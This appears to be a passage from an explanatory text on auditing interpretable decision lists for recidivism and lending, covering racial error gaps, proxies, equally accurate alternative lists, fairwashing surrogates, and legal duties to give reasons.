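An auditor can learn a good deal from this table without any data. A 19-year-old man with no record gets a "yes", and a 19-year-old woman with no record gets a "no". The man's answer changes to "no" on his 21st birthday. A woman with three priors gets a "no" at 20 and a "yes" at 21, which is odd, since the list otherwise treats youth as a sign of risk. The likely cause is the length penalty. An extra rule has to correct at least 32 errors to offset it, and there may have been too few women under 21 with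 two or three priors for a rule about them to do so. The lack of such a rule is therefore not good evidence that these women are unlikely to reoffend.

A defendant can also check the list's answer, which depends on three facts. COMPAS, by contrast, depends on a long questionnaire, and Angelino and colleagues point out that many of the answers are hard to verify. One sample questionnaire asks whether a parent was ever in prison and how often the person barely has enough money to get by. More questions also mean more chances of error. People have miscalculated even a published score with nine factors in serious criminal trials.

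The list does not mention race. Angelino and colleagues also ran CORELS with race among the features, and none of the best lists used it. Yet among defendants who were not charged again, their lists wrongly predicted "yes" much more often for Black people than for white people. Among those who were charged again, the lists wrongly predicted "no" more often for white people. COMPAS had the same pattern of errors, which was central to the news organisation ProPublica's claim that COMPAS was racially biased.

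Angelino and colleagues' suggested explanation is that Black defendants in these records tended to be younger and had more past crimes, 4.4 on average against 2.6 for white defendants. Suppose that, among 1,000 Black and 1,000 white defendants who will not be charged again, 300 Black and 150 white defendants have more than three priors. Line 3 then wrongly flags 30% of the Black defendants and 15% of the white defendants, although it treats any two people with the same record alike. An auditor can't find the real percentages from the list alone and needs records of each person's race, priors and outcome.

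### Proxies, labels and missing facts

A proxy is a feature that carries information about another because the two are correlated. De Laat (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, gives the example of redlining, in which lenders refuse credit to whole neighbourhoods. A rule that rejects applicants from a postcode can exclude an ethnic group without naming it. An auditor who knows the area may suspect this from reading the rule, but needs data on who lives there to measure the effect.

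Many proxies are also useful predictors. In the Florida records, priors are correlated with race but also help predict new charges. De Laat notes that if the developer deletes only race, the model can still discriminate through the correlated features. Deleting those too would remove much of the information needed for prediction. Caruana prefers to keep sensitive features in the data and use a model that shows what it has learned from them, so that people can then remove the bias.

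The labels in the training data may be skewed. The Florida label records a new charge, not a new crime, so someone who commits a crime and is never caught counts as a "no". If police patrol one district more heavily, its residents will be charged more often for the same behaviour and will have more priors. Comparing error rates between groups will not expose this, because the comparison uses the same labels. In de Laat's example, prejudice against women affects who counts as "fit" in the data used to train a university admissions program.

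Facts missing from the data also cause trouble. The features in the pneumonia data covered patients' histories, examinations and test results, but not their treatment, which was the real reason for the asthma rule. The doctors who explained the rule knew about the treatment from their own experience.

de Laat argues that an organisation can account for a model only if it discloses how it collected the data, built the model and uses it. Sometimes the data an auditor needs do not exist. Hall, Cox and colleagues (2021), in *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning*, explain that US lenders may not collect applicants' race or ethnicity except for mortgages. An auditor of other loans can't calculate error rates by race directly, so reading the rules for likely proxies becomes more important.

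### Many lists, about equally accurate

Someone who reads the Florida list might conclude that sex matters for predicting new charges. But when Angelino and colleagues allowed CORELS to use only age and priors, it found this list, whose accuracy was also comparable to that of COMPAS:

1. If priors = more than 3, then yes.
2. Else if age = under 25 and priors = 2–3, then yes.
3. Else no.

The Rashomon set is the collection of models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. In *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists*, Mata, Kanamori and Arimura (2022) computed the whole set on the Florida data for lists with at most two rules and a default. They used 64 candidate conditions, which gave about 33,000 possible lists. The best list was wrong on 34.8% of the training cases.

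Some decision lists were at most one percentage point less accurate than the best list. One of these gave a different prediction from the best list for 11% of the defendants. For 29% of the defendants, at least one of these lists gave a different prediction from the best one, so their predictions depended on which of several almost equally accurate lists a court chose.

Mata and colleagues also print two lists that are a little further from the best:

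| | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | juvenile felonies and a current felony charge: yes | male and any juvenile crime: yes |
| Rule 2 | no juvenile misdemeanours and more than 3 priors: yes | aged 18–20 and no priors: yes |
| Default | no | no |
| Accuracy | 62.5% | 60.9% |
| Racial gap in the share of "yes" answers | 8.3 points | 5.2 points |

The two lists have no rule in common and make different predictions for 32.5% of the defendants. An auditor can see exactly which facts each list uses, but neither list is good evidence about which facts are most closely related to crime, let alone what causes it.

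The same thing happens with medical data. In *Learning Auditable Classifier Models*, Krishnamoorthy (2026) trained two models on the same breast-tumour data, but removed one feature before training the second. A rule in the first model used a measure based on the radius of cell nuclei, and a rule in the second used one based on their area. The two rules picked out exactly the same patients.

CORELS returned nearly the same list in all ten of Angelino and colleagues' runs. This may reassure an auditor somewhat, but any two runs shared most of their training data, and a program that always picks the best list will often pick the same one even if hundreds of others are almost as good.

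Because there are many good lists, an auditor can also ask the developer to look for one that is about as accurate without a feature people object to, as in the case of sex. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, describe a fast way to find nearly all the near-best small decision trees for a data set. They prove that a variant of the method finds every near-best decision list up to a chosen length, provided each line tests a single feature. A user can then pick the model with, say, the smallest gap between two groups.

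A fairer list may still be less accurate. Among Mata and colleagues' lists within one point of the best accuracy, the smallest racial gap in the rate of "yes" answers was about 10 points. Reducing the gap to 2 points meant accepting lists up to 7 points less accurate. Their lists had at most two rules, so longer lists might offer a better trade-off.

### Conditions that a reader cannot check

A condition can look clear and still mislead. Suppose a list for the pneumonia patients contained the rule "if heart rate is below 40, then high risk". The rule looks sensible, since a pulse that slow is often dangerous. But Caruana and colleagues looked at the model's curve for heart rate, checked the data, and found that 91% of the patients had a recorded heart rate of 0. The hospitals had entered 0 whenever the rate was normal or nobody had measured it, so the rule would match nearly everyone.

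Other conditions depend on someone's judgement. One of the CORELS lists for weapons searches in New York predicts "no weapon" if the reason for the stop was "furtive movements". The rule is easy to understand, but whether it applies depends on what the police officer chose to write on the form.

Patterns for matching text are hard to read. The pattern `[0-9]{1,4}/[0-9]{2}` matches one to four digits, a slash and two more digits, so it finds a case number such as 1432/03, but also the date 24/12 and the blood pressure 120/80. Real patterns are often many times longer, and a reader may need to run them on examples to find out what they match.

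In the extreme case, the condition itself depends on a black box. A court could use the one-rule list "if the COMPAS score is high, detain; else release". The list is as short as possible, but an auditor could not learn from it why a defendant's score was high.

Arithmetic can also make a condition hard to judge. Krishnamoorthy designed a method called RPTE to be easy to audit, yet one of its rules for heart disease multiplies a patient's cholesterol by the code for a heart scan result and checks whether the product is at most 628.5. A cardiologist could calculate the product but would have trouble judging whether 628.5 is a reasonable limit.

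Krishnamoorthy also measured how much an auditor would have to read. The tests covered 12 data sets, mostly medical, and counted the conditions in each whole model and those behind one prediction. These are the averages:

| Method | Conditions in the whole model | Conditions per prediction | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPTE (a few trees that share no features) | 72 | 30 | 0.830 |
| RuleFit (weighted rules) | 78 | 78 | 0.831 |
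| XGBoost (up to 200 trees added together) | 1,773 | 279 | 0.838 |
| Random forest (50 or 100 trees that vote) | 8,759 | 342 | 0.837 |
| EBM (a curve for each feature) | 13,597 | 29 | 0.853 |

An auditor could read a whole RPTE or RuleFit model in an afternoon, and both have an AUC less than one point below XGBoost's. The figure for EBM overstates how hard it is to read, because it counts every small step in a curve as a separate condition, while a person can take in the whole curve at a glance. One data set with 178 features also raises EBM's average, and the median is only 514 conditions.

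In the RuleFit models, readable rules do not always make a readable decision. On five of the data sets, an average of 7 to 19 rules matched each case, and in one instance 35 did. Some of these rules had opposing weights. In a model that classifies crabs, two rules each covered 38 animals, 36 of which were the same. One rule had a weight of −1.23 and the other +0.17, so a reader cannot tell from either rule alone what the model concludes about those crabs.

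A decision list avoids this problem because only one rule decides each case. However, Krishnamoorthy's experiments did not include a decision list, and nobody timed human auditors. Counting conditions also gives "sex = male" the same weight as the cholesterol product.

### A list that hides another model

A company may make its decisions with a black box and show the auditor a decision list that imitates it. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) showed how a company could use such a list to make an unfair black box look fair.

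Their program, LaundryML, is a modified version of CORELS. It takes the black box's answers as the correct ones and looks for lists with a low score:

score = (1 − β) × share of cases where the list and the black box disagree + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

Unfairness is the gap between two groups in the share of "yes" answers, and β sets how much weight the program gives to making a list look fair. The program produces many lists, and the company can show the auditor whichever one suits it.

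In an invented example, a black box approves loans for 500 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women, a gap of 20 points. One surrogate list agrees with it on 97% of cases and has the same gap. A second list understates the gap, approving 425 men and 375 women, a difference of 5 points. It needs to change only 75 answers for each sex, so it can still agree with the black box on 92.5% of cases. If the two lists are equally long, the first scores better when β is 0 (0.03 against 0.075, where lower is better), and the second scores better when β is 0.5 (0.0625 against 0.115).

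Hiding unfairness is even easier when the disadvantaged group is small. If only one applicant in ten were a woman, a list could close the whole 20-point gap by changing the answers for one woman in five, and it would still agree with the black box on 98% of all cases. Aïvodji and colleagues tried their method on census data about income and on the Florida records, and report that it found lists that closely matched the black boxes but were considerably less unfair.

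Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether explanations of this kind would persuade experts in *How do I fool you?* (2019). They built a bail classifier that used race and gender, and made it from readable rules so that they could also show people how it worked and ask whether they would trust it. Then they generated a surrogate that left out race and gender and included features that experts would expect, such as previous jail time and failures to appear in court.

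Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier when shown the surrogate than when shown the classifier itself. The surrogates were unordered rule sets, but the method works by choosing which features to show, and this would be just as possible with a decision list.

Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove that a surrogate can agree with the black box in every case and still mislead. If everyone in one postcode belongs to a certain ethnic group and nobody elsewhere does, a list that tests the postcode will give the same answers as a classifier that tests ethnicity.

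An auditor should therefore find out whether the list actually makes the decisions. If the company says it does, the auditor can apply the list to past cases, and a single unexplained mismatch disproves the claim. If the company admits that the list is a surrogate, the auditor should look at where it disagrees with the black box. In the example with few women, every disagreement would be over a woman whom the black box refuses and the list approves, and the overall agreement of 98% would conceal this pattern.

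### Legal duties to give reasons

In some fields, the law requires a reason for each decision. Under the US rules that Hall and colleagues described in 2021, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons in writing. The reasons must be specific and accurately describe features that the lender considered, but the lender need not explain how or why those features affected the decision. Official commentary suggests that more than four reasons may not be meaningful to a consumer.

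When a lender refuses a loan because of a rule in a decision list, it can name the features in that rule, which would probably satisfy the requirement. This may still not help the applicant much. With the three-line loan list, an applicant who found a job was refused again.

Refusals by the default rule are harder to explain. If ten rules each approve some applicants and the default refuses everyone else, a refused applicant has matched none of the ten. The lender must choose which failed conditions to report, and the regulation's sample methods for choosing are designed for scoring systems. A surrogate list is a worse basis for the letter, because its features may not be the ones the lender considered.

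The same law forbids lenders to treat applicants differently because of their sex. An auditor can check for this by reading the list alone. A lender that used a rule like line 1 of the Florida list, which applies only to men, would break the law whatever the list's error rates.

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats scoring people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. Article 86 lets a person seriously affected by a decision based on such a score ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A lender using a decision list can explain much of the decision itself by stating which rule fired and which earlier rules did not. Explaining the system's role depends on what the lender's staff did with the list's output, such as whether anyone reviewed it or could overrule it.
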